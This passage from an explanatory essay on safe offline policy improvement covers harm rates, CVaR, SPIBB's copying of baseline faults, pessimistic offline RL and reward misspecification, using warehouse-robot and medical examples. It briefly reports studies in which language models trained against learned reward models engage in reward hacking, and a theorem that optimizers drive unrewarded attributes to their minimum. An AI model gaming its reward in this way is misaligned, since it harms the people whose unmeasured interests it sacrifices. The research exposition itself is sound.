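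Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, offer a similar "no-harm guarantee" for language models, and their results show what can happen with larger weights. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N answers to a prompt and a separate scoring model picks one. A larger N produces more good answers, but also more bad answers that the scoring model overrates. Their rule uses logged data to estimate how much each N would improve on a single answer, and computes lower bounds on the improvement that hold for all the options simultaneously. It picks the N with the highest bound, or keeps N = 1 if no bound is above zero.

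The guarantee is asymptotic. Under it, the chance of doing at least as well as the original model is at least 1 − α − o(1), where α plays the role of δ and o(1) is an error that vanishes as the dataset grows. The guarantee doesn't specify how large that error is for any particular dataset.

The researchers tested the rule on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with 3,973 logged prompts, α = 0.05 and N up to 256. In four of six combinations of language model and scoring model, the rule never chose an N that lowered average accuracy. In the other two, it chose such an N in 14% and 12% of 100 repetitions. These figures are well above 5%, though they aren't an exact check of the guarantee because the researchers measured accuracy on separate test questions. With N up to 512, the figures rose to 33% and 24%.

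The losses were small, averaging 0.19 and 0.05 percentage points of accuracy in the two cases. Choosing the N with the highest estimate, without a lower bound, lowered accuracy in 73% and 53% of repetitions. So the rule helped a great deal, though it failed more often than its 5% target.

This is probably because best-of-256 favors answers the model rarely gives, and a single logged answer can count up to 256 times. At that setting, the 3,973 prompts carried about as much information as 25 equally weighted ones. A version of the rule that used only reweighted rewards, without predictions of the missing ones, was noisier and therefore more cautious. It lowered accuracy in at most 1% of repetitions but gave up much of the benefit. In one combination where larger values of N helped, its average gain was 0.38 percentage points, compared with 2.23 for the main version.

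## Can a better average hide worse outcomes for some?

Suppose all the assumptions hold and the new policy has a higher expected return than the old one. Some outcomes can still get worse, even if the reward counts all of them. The new policy might cause more collisions but make up for them with more deliveries. It might have an occasional disastrous shift, or help most people and harm a few.

### Trading collisions for deliveries

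A faster policy for the warehouse averages 115 deliveries and 0.4 collisions a shift. Its expected return is 115 − 0.4 × 50 = 95, compared with 90 for the current fleet, so it passes the test. But it would also double collisions, from about 219 a year to 438. More data wouldn't change the result, because the test is working correctly. The reward deducts the value of 50 deliveries for each collision, and the faster policy makes 75 more deliveries for each extra collision.

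A higher collision penalty could change which policy scores higher, but at any fixed penalty, enough extra deliveries can make up for extra collisions. At 100 points per collision, a policy with 0.4 collisions would need 120 deliveries to match the current fleet's score. Preventing this would require a separate limit on collisions.

People often accept trades like this, for instance when they raise a speed limit. But here the owner gets most of the benefit from faster deliveries, while the robots collide with the packers. A packer told that the new policy was "safe" would probably not expect twice as many collisions.

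### Rare disasters

The fleet's current policy, which has at most one collision a shift, has the same expected return as the policy mentioned earlier that has ten collisions in one shift out of 50. But the current policy's worst shifts return 50, compared with −400 for the other policy.

A measure called conditional value at risk (CVaR) can tell them apart. It is the average return over the worst runs, and the user chooses what share of runs to include:

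| Share of shifts included | Steady policy | Pile-up policy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 90 | 90 |
| Worst 20% | 50 | 50 |
| Worst 5% | 50 | −100 |
| Worst 2% | 50 | −400 |

The choice of share matters a lot. At 20%, the two policies look the same, because most of the shifts in the pile-up policy's worst 20% have no collision.

A smaller share reveals rarer disasters but leaves less data to estimate them. A log of 100 shifts under the pile-up policy has about a 13% chance of containing no pile-ups, in which case the policy would look better than the steady one by any measure. The owner could require the new policy's CVaR to be at least as high as the old one's, but testing this would take much more data than testing the average.

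To compare algorithms, Scholl and colleagues used the average over the worst 1% of runs, which is also a CVaR. But each run involved learning a policy from a new dataset, so their figure shows how poorly the algorithms do with unlucky data, not how bad outcomes can get after a policy is deployed.

### People who end up worse off

CVaR describes bad shifts but not who loses out in them. A policy could have no bad shifts and still leave the same few people worse off every time.

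The harm rate is the share of people who would be worse off under the new policy than under the current one. Statisticians define it by assigning each person two potential outcomes, one under each policy.

harm rate = Pr( outcome under new policy < outcome under baseline )

Jin and Egami give the example of a treatment that helps 60% of a group and harms the other 40% by the same amount. A method that maximizes the average would treat everyone.

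A small drop in the average outcome can be enough to avoid some of this harm. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) gives an example with four patients who can each have surgery or medication at each of two steps. If all four have surgery both times, their outcomes add up to 30, the highest possible total. But at each step, surgery leaves two of the four worse off than medication would, so the average harm rate is 1/2. With surgery at the first step and medication at the second, the total is 29 and the harm rate is 1/4.

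The second operation therefore adds one point to the total but makes two patients worse off. If medication were the baseline at that step, a test against it would approve the surgery, because the patients' outcomes total 12 with surgery and 11 with medication.

The harm rate doesn't measure how much people lose, so a patient who gets a mild headache counts the same as one who dies. Li and colleagues also define a "harm value", which is the average size of the losses, with gains counting as zero.

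The harm rate can also hide harm within a single person. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (Yan, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) separates a treatment's direct effect from its indirect effect through something else it changes, such as toxicity in the case of a cancer drug. In one example, the direct effect harms half of the people and the indirect effect harms the other half, but in each person the other effect offsets the harm, so the overall harm rate is zero. A doctor who knew about the two effects might still look for a way to keep the helpful one and avoid the harmful one.

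### Why a perfect trial can't measure the harm rate

Nobody can observe both of a person's potential outcomes, because a patient who takes a drug can't also go without it. Mueller and Pearl (2022), in *Personalized Decision Making*, describe a trial in which 10% of patients die with a drug and 10% die without it. The drug may do nothing, or it may save 10% of patients and kill another 10%, and the trial's results would be the same in both cases.

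The same problem arises when the new policy is clearly better on average. Suppose a trial is so large that its results are exact, and 50% of people recover under the old policy and 70% under the new one. Here are two of the ways in which 100 people could divide up:

| | Least possible harm | Most possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Recover under both policies | 50 | 20 |
| Recover only under the new policy | 20 | 50 |
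| Recover only under the old policy | 0 | 30 |
| Recover under neither | 30 | 0 |

Both columns have 50 recoveries under the old policy and 70 under the new one, so the trial can't distinguish between them. If p0 is the recovery rate under the baseline and p1 is the rate under the new policy, then:

max(0, p0 − p1) ≤ harm rate ≤ min(p0, 1 − p1)

The new policy harms people who would recover under the old one but not under the new one. The share of people harmed therefore can't exceed the share who recover under the old policy or the share who don't recover under the new one, and the smaller of these is the upper limit. The lower limit is above zero only if the new policy has a lower recovery rate, in which case at least p0 − p1 of the people are harmed. If the recovery rate is p0 = 0.5 under the old policy and p1 = 0.7 under the new one, the harm rate is between 0 and 0.3.

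*Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (Dawid and Senn, 2023) shows that a trial alone determines the harm rate only if at least one option has a certain outcome. For example, if nobody recovers under the old policy, the new one can't make anyone worse off.

Knowing more about the people can narrow the range. Suppose half of them have a mild illness and half have a severe one. The mild cases recover 90% of the time under either policy, while the severe cases recover 10% of the time under the old policy and 50% under the new one. The overall rates are still 50% and 70%. But only 10% of the mild cases fail to recover under the new policy, and only 10% of the severe cases would have recovered under the old one, so the harm rate is at most 10% in each group, which lowers the overall upper limit from 30% to 10%. As Yan and colleagues explain, calculating the limits within each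 group before averaging can narrow the range but never widen it.

### Limiting the worst case

Because the true harm rate is unknown, some methods limit how high it can be. Jin and Egami use data from a randomized experiment and treat a new person only if the evidence against harm is strong enough.

The method marks everyone in the experiment whom the treatment might harm, which includes treated people who did badly and untreated people who did well. Anyone the treatment would harm gets a mark whether or not they were treated, so the marks can overstate the harm but not understate it. Many marks are false alarms, since an untreated person who did well might have done just as well with the treatment. To reduce false alarms, the method counts only the treated or only the untreated people of each kind, whichever group it predicts will have fewer marks.

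A prediction model then ranks people by their expected gain divided by their worst-case harm rate. In effect, the method goes down the ranking, treating people until the marked people it has reached make up a share α of everyone in the count. The chance that a new person from the same population gets the treatment and is worse off for it is then at most α. This holds with limited data and even if the prediction model is poor, though fewer people benefit when the model is poor.

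The limit applies to the whole population, including people who don't get the treatment. Jin and Egami point out that treating a random 2.5% of people would satisfy a limit of 2.5% even if the treatment harmed every one of them. In a population of a million, that limit allows harm to 25,000 people.

The method was tested on data from an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to talk people out of a conspiracy theory they believed. The outcome was whether a person's belief score ended below 50. Among the 667 people in the test group, the score ended below 50 for 27.4% of those who had the persuasive conversation and 10.0% of those who had a neutral one. The persuasive conversation harms someone in this sense if their score would have ended below 50 after the neutral conversation but not after the persuasive one.

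Based on these two percentages alone, the harm rate could be anything from zero to 10%. Using what they knew about the participants, Jin and Egami estimated that treating everyone would have a worst-case harm rate of 3.92%, which exceeded their limit of 2.5%. Their method treated 605 of the 667 people, with an estimated worst-case harm rate of 2.47%. Under their method, an estimated 25.4% of people ended up with a score below 50, compared with 27.4% if everyone had the persuasive conversation.

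In a group of 667, the method would therefore persuade about 13 fewer people to protect at most about 10 from harm. That isn't obviously a good trade, though all the estimates are noisy. The 3.92% estimate has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points, so treating everyone might not have exceeded the limit.

### Ranking groups by gain and harm

Scauda, Freidling and Zhao (2026), in *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions*, independently arrived at a similar ranking and extended it to more than two treatments. They start from the policy in use and ask which groups of people to move to a different treatment. The goal is the highest possible average outcome, as long as the worst-case harm stays within a budget. Each move gets a score:

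score = average gain / worst-case harm

The policymaker starts with the highest-scoring moves and continues until the harm budget runs out. If the budget runs out partway through a group, the policymaker moves only a random part of that group.

In one example, switching to the best treatment would raise the success rate from 15% to 65% in one group and from 55% to 95% in another. A policymaker who cared only about the average gain would start with the first group, which gains 50 points rather than 40. But the switch could harm up to 15% of the first group and at most 5% of the second, because only 5% of the second group do badly on the best treatment. Dividing each group's gain by its worst-case harm gives a score of 3.3 for the first group and 8 for the second, so the second group gets priority.

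Scauda and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, moving some people to an in-between treatment, instead of straight to the best one for their group, cannot achieve a better average for the same harm budget.

The researchers tried the ranking on data from 987 breast cancer patients in I-SPY2, a trial that compared many treatments. Taking harm into account changed the order of the groups substantially. But in simulations with the trial's sample sizes, the estimated top three or top six groups included only about half of the true ones. The researchers warn against using the results as clinical advice. They also acknowledge that a limit on harm for the whole population doesn't protect every individual or subgroup, so one group could bear most of the permitted harm.

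Li and colleagues study decisions made in sequence. They subtract from each reward a penalty proportional to the estimated harm rate, then run an ordinary learning algorithm on the adjusted rewards. Their method needs a single estimate of the harm rate, so they must assume how strongly a person's two potential outcomes are correlated.

The assumed correlation between a person's outcomes with and without treatment can make a big difference to the estimated harm rate. Suppose a treatment raises the outcome by 1 on average, and the standard deviation is 2 with or without the treatment. The formula from Li and colleagues gives a harm rate of 36% if the correlation is zero and 13% if it is 0.9. We can't estimate the correlation from the data, so they recommend trying a range of values.

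The method was tested on 8,916 synthetic HIV patients, with harm measured against a fixed reference treatment. The treatment decisions in the records had an average outcome of 3.35 and a harm rate of 38%. A policy that ignored harm had an average outcome of 6.06 and a harm rate of 27%, better than the recorded decisions on both measures. With a moderate penalty for harm and an assumed correlation of zero, the average outcome was 5.11 and the harm rate was 8%. Adding the penalty therefore reduced the harm rate further but lost some of the improvement in the average outcome.

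### Should a harm rate stop a treatment that saves lives?

Limiting the harm rate can mean withholding a treatment that would raise the average. Much of the debate about whether this is right concerns another example from Mueller and Pearl. In a randomized trial, a drug for a deadly disease raises survival from 21% to 49% in both men and women. Based on the trial alone, the harm rate for either sex could be anywhere from zero to 21%.

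After the drug's approval, patients choose for themselves, and 70% of each sex take it. Among women, 27% of those who take the drug survive, compared with 70% of those who don't. Among men, 70% survive in both groups. Together with the trial, these figures reveal the harm rate. For men, the reasoning goes like this:

- The men who choose the drug and survive make up 49% of all men (70% of 70%). In the trial, where men took the drug whether they wanted it or not, survival was also 49%. So the men who would avoid the drug must all die if they take it.
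- These men are 30% of the total, and 70% of them survive without the drug. The drug would therefore kill 21% of all men who would otherwise live.
- Survival without the drug in the trial was 21%, and the men who would avoid it account for all of those survivors. The men who choose the drug would therefore all die without it, so it saves 49% of all men.

By the same kind of reasoning, the drug saves 28% of women and kills none. Mueller and Pearl conclude that women should not hesitate to take it, while the 21% risk is a serious concern for men.

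The calculation requires the patients in the trial to be like those who later choose for themselves, which Dawid and Senn find very implausible. They cite the arthritis trial TARGET, in which two parts had nearly identical protocols but their patients differed in important ways. They also show that the exact answers depend on the numbers Mueller and Pearl chose. With other survival figures for the patients who choose for themselves, the harm rate could be anywhere from zero to 12%.

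Their strongest objection is ethical. Suppose a doctor gives the drug only if the chance of benefit is more than three times the chance of harm. Men wouldn't get it, because their 49% chance of benefit is less than three times their 21% chance of harm. Withholding the drug from 1,000 men would spare the 210 it would have killed, but the 490 it would have saved would die, so 210 would survive instead of 490.

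It would be better to find out which men the drug helps. In this example, asking them would be enough, because the men who want the drug are exactly the ones who have no chance of surviving without it. If those men took it and the others didn't, 70% of all men would survive. Mueller and Pearl suggest looking for a marker that identifies the men at risk. The disagreement is about what to do without such information.

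Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, generalize the ethical objection, arguing that if policymakers give extra weight to this kind of harm when the outcome is death, "in general, more people will die". They add that patients will almost never know whether a treatment harmed them in this sense, so nobody can check such a policy's results by direct observation.

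They also describe a definition of harm that an experiment can measure, in which a treatment harms a patient if people with the same known characteristics do worse on average with it than without it. An overall average can hide this kind of harm too. Suppose a new policy raises recovery from 50% to 80% among younger patients and lowers it from 50% to 40% among older patients. If the two groups are the same size, the average rises from 50% to 60%, and the policy passes a test against the baseline. But the harm to older patients shows up in the trial, and keeping them on the old treatment would raise the average to 65% without reducing recovery among younger patients.

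Sarvet and Stensrud say they don't promote either definition. In their reply to a commentary by Mueller and Pearl, *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024), they argue that people who use either one will make equivalent decisions in uncontroversial cases.

Other critics object that giving extra weight to harm is incoherent. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, discuss Gelman and Mikhaeil's example of two versions of Russian roulette, one that kills the player with probability 1/6 and one that does so with probability 1/7. If the two outcomes are independent, switching to the less deadly version has a 6/42 chance of saving a player who would have died and a 5/42 chance of killing one who would have lived. Someone who considers a death caused by switching twice as bad as a death caused by not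 switching would therefore choose the deadlier version.

Koch and colleagues reply that the same numbers can make sense in another setting. Suppose a defendant has a 1/6 chance of rearrest if released and a 1/7 chance if required to post cash bail. Bail would then prevent a rearrest in about 14% of cases and cause one in about 12%. A judge might reasonably think it worse to cause harm by coercion than to fail to prevent it. They prove that such preferences are consistent if they apply to both potential outcomes together and not just to the one that happens.

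The proof shows that these preferences are consistent, but they can still be bad. In Russian roulette, only the player's survival matters, so choosing the deadlier version is clearly a mistake. Giving extra weight to harm seems more reasonable when a government or company imposes a change on people who didn't ask for it, though more people may still die as a result.

### The baseline decides who counts as harmed

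Whether a death counts as harm depends on which policy is the baseline. If the men in Mueller and Pearl's example already took the drug, withdrawing it would harm the 49% it saves and help the 21% it kills. A 20% limit on the harm rate would therefore rule out both introducing the drug where men don't take it and withdrawing it where they do.

Scauda and colleagues say their method needs a reference policy because harm is "inherently relative". Jin and Egami compare each person's outcome with what it would have been without treatment, and Li and colleagues compare it with the outcome under a reference treatment or policy. These methods use individual outcomes instead of averages, but they still measure safety relative to a baseline.

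A bad enough baseline makes a limit on the harm rate easy to meet. If only 2% of patients recover under the old policy, a new policy can make at most 2% worse off. Any new policy would then meet a 2.5% limit, even one under which nobody recovers.

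## Which faults of the old policy does the new one keep?

A new policy can keep the old one's faults because the guarantee allows them or because the algorithm copies them. The guarantee allows a fleet that has collisions on every shift to keep having them, but doesn't require it to. An algorithm that searches for the highest return would avoid the collisions if the logs contained enough evidence of how to do so. Copying is more troublesome because it can preserve a fault even when the fault is clear from the logs and the reward penalizes it.

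The method of Thomas and colleagues, which tests a whole new policy at once, takes only a low standard of performance from the old policy. SPIBB, the method of Laroche and colleagues, also copies some of the old policy's actions.

### How SPIBB copies the old policy

SPIBB stands for "safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping". As Galesloot and colleagues set it out, the algorithm works like this:

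1. Count how many times the logs record each action in each state, and fit a model of the environment to the logs.
2. Mark every action whose count in a given state is at or below a threshold.
3. Give each marked action exactly the probability that the baseline gives it.
4. In each state, move all the remaining probability to the unmarked action with the highest estimated return.
5. Recompute the estimated returns under the new policy, and repeat step 4 until the policy stops changing.

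Suppose the warehouse logs contain 1,000 visits to one crossing, where a robot can wait (A), go the long way round (B) or cut across the packing line (C). Under the old policy, the robot cut across five times and hit someone each time. The threshold is 7, and B has the highest estimated return.

| Action | Times recorded | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: wait | 700 | 70% | 0% |
| B: long way round | 295 | 29.5% | 99.5% |
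| C: cut across | 5 | 0.5% | 0.5% |

The new policy still cuts across the packing line (action C) in 0.5% of visits. The evidence against C is fairly strong, since all five recorded uses ended in a collision, which would happen only about 3% of the time if C caused a collision half the time. But the rule depends only on the number of records, not on the outcomes they contain.

C can even do more damage than before. If the new policy sends robots through the crossing four times as often, collisions from C rise from about 5 to about 20 over the same period, though the robots are no more likely to cut across on any one visit. The algorithm includes these collisions in its estimates, but at 50 points each, they subtract an average of 0.25 points per visit. Sending more robots through the crossing therefore raises the total score if each extra visit adds more than a quarter of a delivery.

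After about 600 more visits, the logs would probably contain eight records of C, enough for the algorithm to drop it, but collecting the three extra records would probably mean three more collisions.

Raising the threshold strengthens the statistical guarantee but makes this kind of copying worse. In Wet Chicken, the proof required a threshold of about 2.07 million records, so an action could go wrong a million times and still keep the probability the old policy gave it.

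### Why not just drop the bad action?

The rule exists because rare actions can also look misleadingly good. Laroche and colleagues tested SPIBB on a five-by-five grid where the baseline made some moves so rarely that even large datasets contained them only once or twice. An algorithm without this rule sometimes based its policy on a lucky result and performed terribly. If the five robots that cut across the packing line had all arrived early and unharmed, most people would want the algorithm to ignore those trips.

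One compromise is to let the algorithm make a rare action less likely but not more likely. In the warehouse, this would remove C immediately. Laroche and colleagues tried this approach but could no longer prove the guarantee. A few bad results may be due to bad luck, and if the action was really the best one available, dropping it makes the policy worse.

In their experiments, this variant was even safer than the version with the proof, and it scored higher in most settings. They attribute this to the baseline's tendency to take better-than-average actions, which would mean that the actions it avoids are usually worth avoiding. When they generated the logs by choosing actions at random instead, the version with the proof did slightly better.

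Soft-SPIBB, the gentler method of Nadjahi and colleagues, would probably drop C too, because removing such a rare action uses little of the error budget. Moving C's 0.5% to B uses about a quarter as much of the budget as moving ten percentage points from A to B. So a method can limit its departures from the baseline without keeping every rare action at its baseline probability.

How much the copying matters depends on the quality of the baseline, which Laroche and colleagues varied in random environments with 50 states. When the baseline's return was only a tenth of the way from random choice to the best possible policy, the ordinary algorithm was better on average and safer than SPIBB, which was too cautious with small datasets. When the baseline was nine-tenths of the way there, only the SPIBB algorithms stayed safe in the worst 1% of runs. Copying is therefore most valuable when the baseline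 is already good, which is why Galesloot and colleagues object to assuming that it is safe.

### Caution carries over too

SPIBB also stops the new policy from doing things that the old policy never did. If the old robots never reversed at a crossing, the count for reversing there is zero and so is its old probability, so the new robots won't reverse there either. This is useful if the old operators had good reasons for not reversing there that nobody wrote into the reward.

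Experiments with other offline algorithms suggest that this inherited caution can be surprisingly strong. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained policies on logs from simulated robots after replacing the rewards with zeros, random values or the negatives of the true rewards. One task was Hopper, in which a one-legged robot has to move forward quickly without falling over. The true reward includes a bonus for staying upright, so the negated reward penalizes staying upright.

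The table gives results for ATAC, one of the algorithms they tested, on a scale where an expert scores about 100:

| Logs | Logged behavior | True reward | Random reward | Negated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium skill | 44.3 | 84.8 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, many policies | 15.0 | 101.5 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| HalfCheetah, medium and expert | 64.4 | 91.5 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

On the medium-skill Hopper logs, the policy trained on the negative of the true reward scored twice as high as the behavior it learned from, and slightly higher than the policy trained on the true reward. It also stayed up for an average of 998 of a possible 1,000 steps, compared with 457 in the logs.

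The explanation has two parts. Many offline algorithms are "pessimistic", meaning that they assign low value to actions whose results are uncertain. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) describes pessimism as encouraging a policy to stay "within the current data distribution". Li, Misra and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm behaves as though it were solving this problem:

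maximize the expected return under the given reward, subject to never leaving the situations and actions in the logs

The limit applies to the whole run. A pessimistic algorithm avoids even an action that is common in the logs if it leads, several steps later, to a situation the logs don't contain.

Staying within the logs also happened to work well. A Hopper run ends when the robot falls, so the longest runs in the medium-skill logs were also the best ones. The researchers also deleted the moment of each fall before training on the wrong rewards. A policy that made the robot fall would therefore take it outside the data, so the algorithm favored policies that kept it upright, whatever the reward.

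HalfCheetah is a running task whose runs never end early, so every run in its logs has the same length and staying within the data doesn't separate good running from bad. When the logs mixed medium and expert runs, the policies trained on wrong rewards did worse than the logged behavior. Hopper logs from many policies gave an intermediate result, because they contained several ways to stay up, not all of them good.

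### How far to trust inherited caution

These results don't show that a developer can ignore the reward. Li, Misra and colleagues used the true score to choose the degree of pessimism separately for each dataset and each wrong reward, which somebody with only the wrong reward couldn't do. Deleting the falls also required knowing what a fall was, which is information about safety even though it isn't in the reward. Some algorithms were also much less robust. On medium-skill logs from a two-legged walker, the logged behavior scored 62.0, while one of them, CQL, scored 1.2 with random rewards.

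The researchers also tested whether training on safe logs produces safe policies. They took 16 datasets from a safety benchmark, deleted every step that had incurred a safety cost and trained ATAC on the rest. To two decimal places, ATAC's policies stayed within the cost limit on nine of the 16 tasks. The best specialized method for each task, which used all the data and knew the cost limit, did so on seven. But on the two tasks in which a simulated car drives in circles, ATAC's costs were five and a half to six times the limit, even though its training data contained no steps with a safety cost.

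A policy learned from safe data may still be unsafe because it doesn't reproduce that data exactly. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026) notes that a policy fitted to imitate logs containing no unsafe states can still have some probability of reaching states outside the logs, so it isn't strictly safe when run.

Later researchers have treated the survival instinct partly as a problem for their experiments. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024) wanted to compare methods that learn a reward from human preferences, but on the usual test data, a policy could do well even with a completely wrong reward. For *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, they therefore built new datasets on which it couldn't. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used datasets from Choi and colleagues for the same reason.

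The caution may also not last if training continues after deployment. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained language models offline with different degrees of conservatism, then trained them further against a learned reward model. The more conservative the offline training was, the more damage reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting errors in the reward) caused. They found that the conservative models gave less varied answers and exploited the reward model's uncertainty faster during the later training.

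The survival instinct also makes some faults harder to correct. If a policy behaves much the same under a wrong reward as under the right one, correcting the reward may not change it much. Li, Misra and colleagues warn that an offline algorithm can pick up social biases from its data, such as racial or gender bias, and that relabeling the data with a different reward can't easily remove them. Suppose judges detained nearly everyone in some group of defendants. The logs would contain few releases from that group, so a pessimistic algorithm would tend to recommend detention even after someone corrected the reward to count the harm of unnecessary detention.

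Whether the new policy keeps a fault depends partly on whether the logs also contain an alternative. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* explains that pessimistic algorithms can compete with any policy that the data cover well, which may be much better than the average behavior in the logs. For example, if robots running the old policy sometimes slowed down at a blind corner, the algorithm can learn to do it every time, but it can't learn this from the logs if they never slowed down there.

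### Can we choose a better baseline?

One reply is that nobody has to compare a new policy with a bad old one. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, for example, compares self-driving vehicles with careful and competent human drivers, a standard that much actual driving doesn't meet. This seems clearly better than accepting any vehicle that drives better than a drunk driver.

How much risk is acceptable from an automated vehicle depends on which human drivers it is compared with. Suppose that, per 100 million miles, drivers as a whole cause 40 injuries, sober and attentive drivers cause 20, and the best tenth of drivers cause 10. An automated vehicle that causes 30 counts as safe if compared with all drivers, but unsafe if compared with either of the other groups. Researchers can measure each group's injury rate, but that doesn't settle which group should be the standard.

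This weakens one of the main arguments for relative safety, that a comparison avoids the difficulty of setting an absolute limit. That is true if the baseline is whatever policy is in use. But someone who picks the baseline knowing these figures is in effect choosing a limit of 40, 20 or 10 injuries. The comparison still helps if driving conditions change, because the limit can change with them. For example, a careful driver would also have more crashes in heavy snow, so the limit would rise.

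A better comparator also doesn't supply a better policy. The description "careful and competent" doesn't give the probability of braking in every situation, so SPIBB couldn't copy such a driver. The method of Thomas and colleagues could use the careful driver's record as its minimum standard, but if no candidate policy met it, the old policy would stay in use with all its faults unless somebody had arranged a different fallback.

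If the better baseline is a policy that someone can write down, SPIBB can copy it, but the logs may come from a different policy. The proof by Laroche and colleagues requires logs that the baseline produced. They also tested SPIBB without this condition, keeping the baseline in the grid problem but generating the logs at random. SPIBB still did significantly better than the other methods in its worst 1% of runs, but it wasn't completely safe when there were 20 or fewer logged runs and the threshold was 10 or less.

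### When the baseline is no one's policy

In medicine or customer service, the old policy may combine the decisions of several people, so someone has to estimate the probability of each action from logs. Simão and colleagues do this by counting. If people chose an action in 30 of 100 logged visits to a state, its estimated probability there is 30%. If a state never appears in the logs, the method gives every action the same probability, even if nobody ever behaved that way.

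They prove that SPIBB still works with this estimate, but with more slack and a higher failure probability. The extra slack is:

(2R / (1 − γ)) × √((3 × states × actions + 4 ln(1/δ′)) / (2N))

R is the largest possible reward, N is the number of logged runs, and the failure probability rises by 2δ′. For a problem with 25 states and five actions, with γ at 0.95 and δ′ at 0.05, keeping the extra slack to 5% of the largest possible return would take about 310,000 runs. As with the other proofs, the method did much better in practice than this suggests. In the experiments, it performed only slightly worse with an estimated baseline than with a known one.

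If several people made the decisions, the estimate blends their habits. Suppose ten supervisors controlled the warehouse robots, and each handled 100 of the 1,000 visits to the crossing. Nine never cut across the packing line, and the tenth did so five times. The blended baseline cuts across in 0.5% of visits, as in the earlier example, and SPIBB copies that rate into every robot's policy. A manager who saw the same logs would probably retrain the tenth supervisor.

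Blending policies can also create combinations that nobody chose. *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning* (2025) distinguishes the long-run behavior of an averaged policy from the average of the separate policies' long-run behavior. For example, one supervisor might send robots fast through a first junction and slowly through a second, while another does the reverse. If a robot chooses at each junction according to the average, a quarter of its runs will be fast through both, which neither supervisor did and which could overheat the brakes.

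Averages are even more misleading when actions are quantities, such as steering angles. If half of the drivers steer left around an obstacle and half steer right, the average of their steering angles leads straight into it. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Policy Improvement Operators* (2022) points out that a single bell curve can't represent such separate habits, and reports that combining several curves worked better.

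Even an accurate blend of the policies that produced the data can be a low standard. One of the datasets in *General Flexible f-divergence for Challenging Offline RL Datasets with Low Stochasticity* (2026) takes half of its data from an expert policy and half from a policy that performs 30% to 50% as well. The average is roughly 65% to 75% of the expert's level, so a new policy could match it and still be much worse than the expert.

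The alternative is to use the logs of one good operator and discard the rest. This loses data, but *Dataset Clustering for Improved Offline Policy Learning* (2024) found that policies learned from a single policy's logs performed better than those learned from much larger mixed logs. In the warehouse, the owner could keep only the records of one of the nine supervisors who never cut across the packing line. With 100 visits instead of 1,000, more actions would fall below the threshold, and the algorithm would have less room to improve. But C's count and baseline probability would both be zero, so the new robots would never cut across at that crossing.

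## What happens to harms that the return does not count?

The warehouse's reward leaves out crushed goods, so a new policy could increase their number from 0.1 to 0.6 a shift, or about 550 more a year, and still meet the guarantee.

### Same return, any amount of damage

The proof needs two warehouses that differ only in whether the boxes are sturdy or flimsy, which nobody records. The old policy takes corners slowly and does the same damage in both warehouses. The new policy takes corners faster, which does more damage only if the boxes are flimsy.

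| | Expected return | Crushed goods per shift |
|---|---|---|
| Old policy, either warehouse | 90 | 0.1 |
| New policy, sturdy boxes | 92 | 0.1 |
| New policy, flimsy boxes | 92 | 0.6 |

The same logs could come from either warehouse, so a method that learns from them would produce the same policy with the same statistical bound, and the bound would be correct in both cases. Changing the 0.6 to any other number wouldn't change the returns, so a guarantee on the return can't imply a limit on the damage, however much data there is. The only limit is the number of boxes in the warehouse.

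A policy can therefore have a higher return and still be worse overall. If the owner would give up 20 deliveries to prevent one crushed item, the old policy is worth 90 − 2 = 88 points, and the new one is worth 92 − 12 = 80 with flimsy boxes. The new policy would pass the test because its return is two points higher, even though it is worth eight points less to the owner. A rule that kept the new policy close to the old one might reduce the damage, but it would limit the policy's behavior rather than its return.

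### Why the damage tends to rise

So far this shows only that uncounted damage can rise. If crushing were unrelated to deliveries and collisions, a new policy would be as likely to reduce it as to increase it. But handling boxes gently takes time that the robots could spend on deliveries, so rough policies tend to have higher returns than gentle ones, and an algorithm that searches for the highest return will tend to pick a rough one.

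Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) turned this argument into a theorem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person values several attributes of the world, but the reward mentions only some of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point an optimizer can raise one attribute only by lowering another. They prove that if the optimization settles on a final state, every unmentioned attribute ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the optimizer could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the reward does mention, so the state would not be final.

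Their example is a system that recommends content. The designers care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they reward only the first two. The true value is the sum of all four, and their squares can't add up to more than 100. The table adds an invented starting point and the assumption that no attribute can go below zero.

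| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Rewarded total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 17 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Both later systems would pass a test that compares their rewarded totals with the starting system's, and the last one would pass by the wider margin. Yet the first change helps people, and the second leaves them worse off than at the start.

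Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also work out when the loss can become arbitrarily large. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, and at least one attribute the reward omits must be able to fall very low. The theorems apply to an optimizer that continues until the reward can't rise any further. A cautious method with a few hundred logged shifts stops long before that, so a single update may well be helpful. The theorems establish the direction in which optimization pushes, but not how much damage one update will do.

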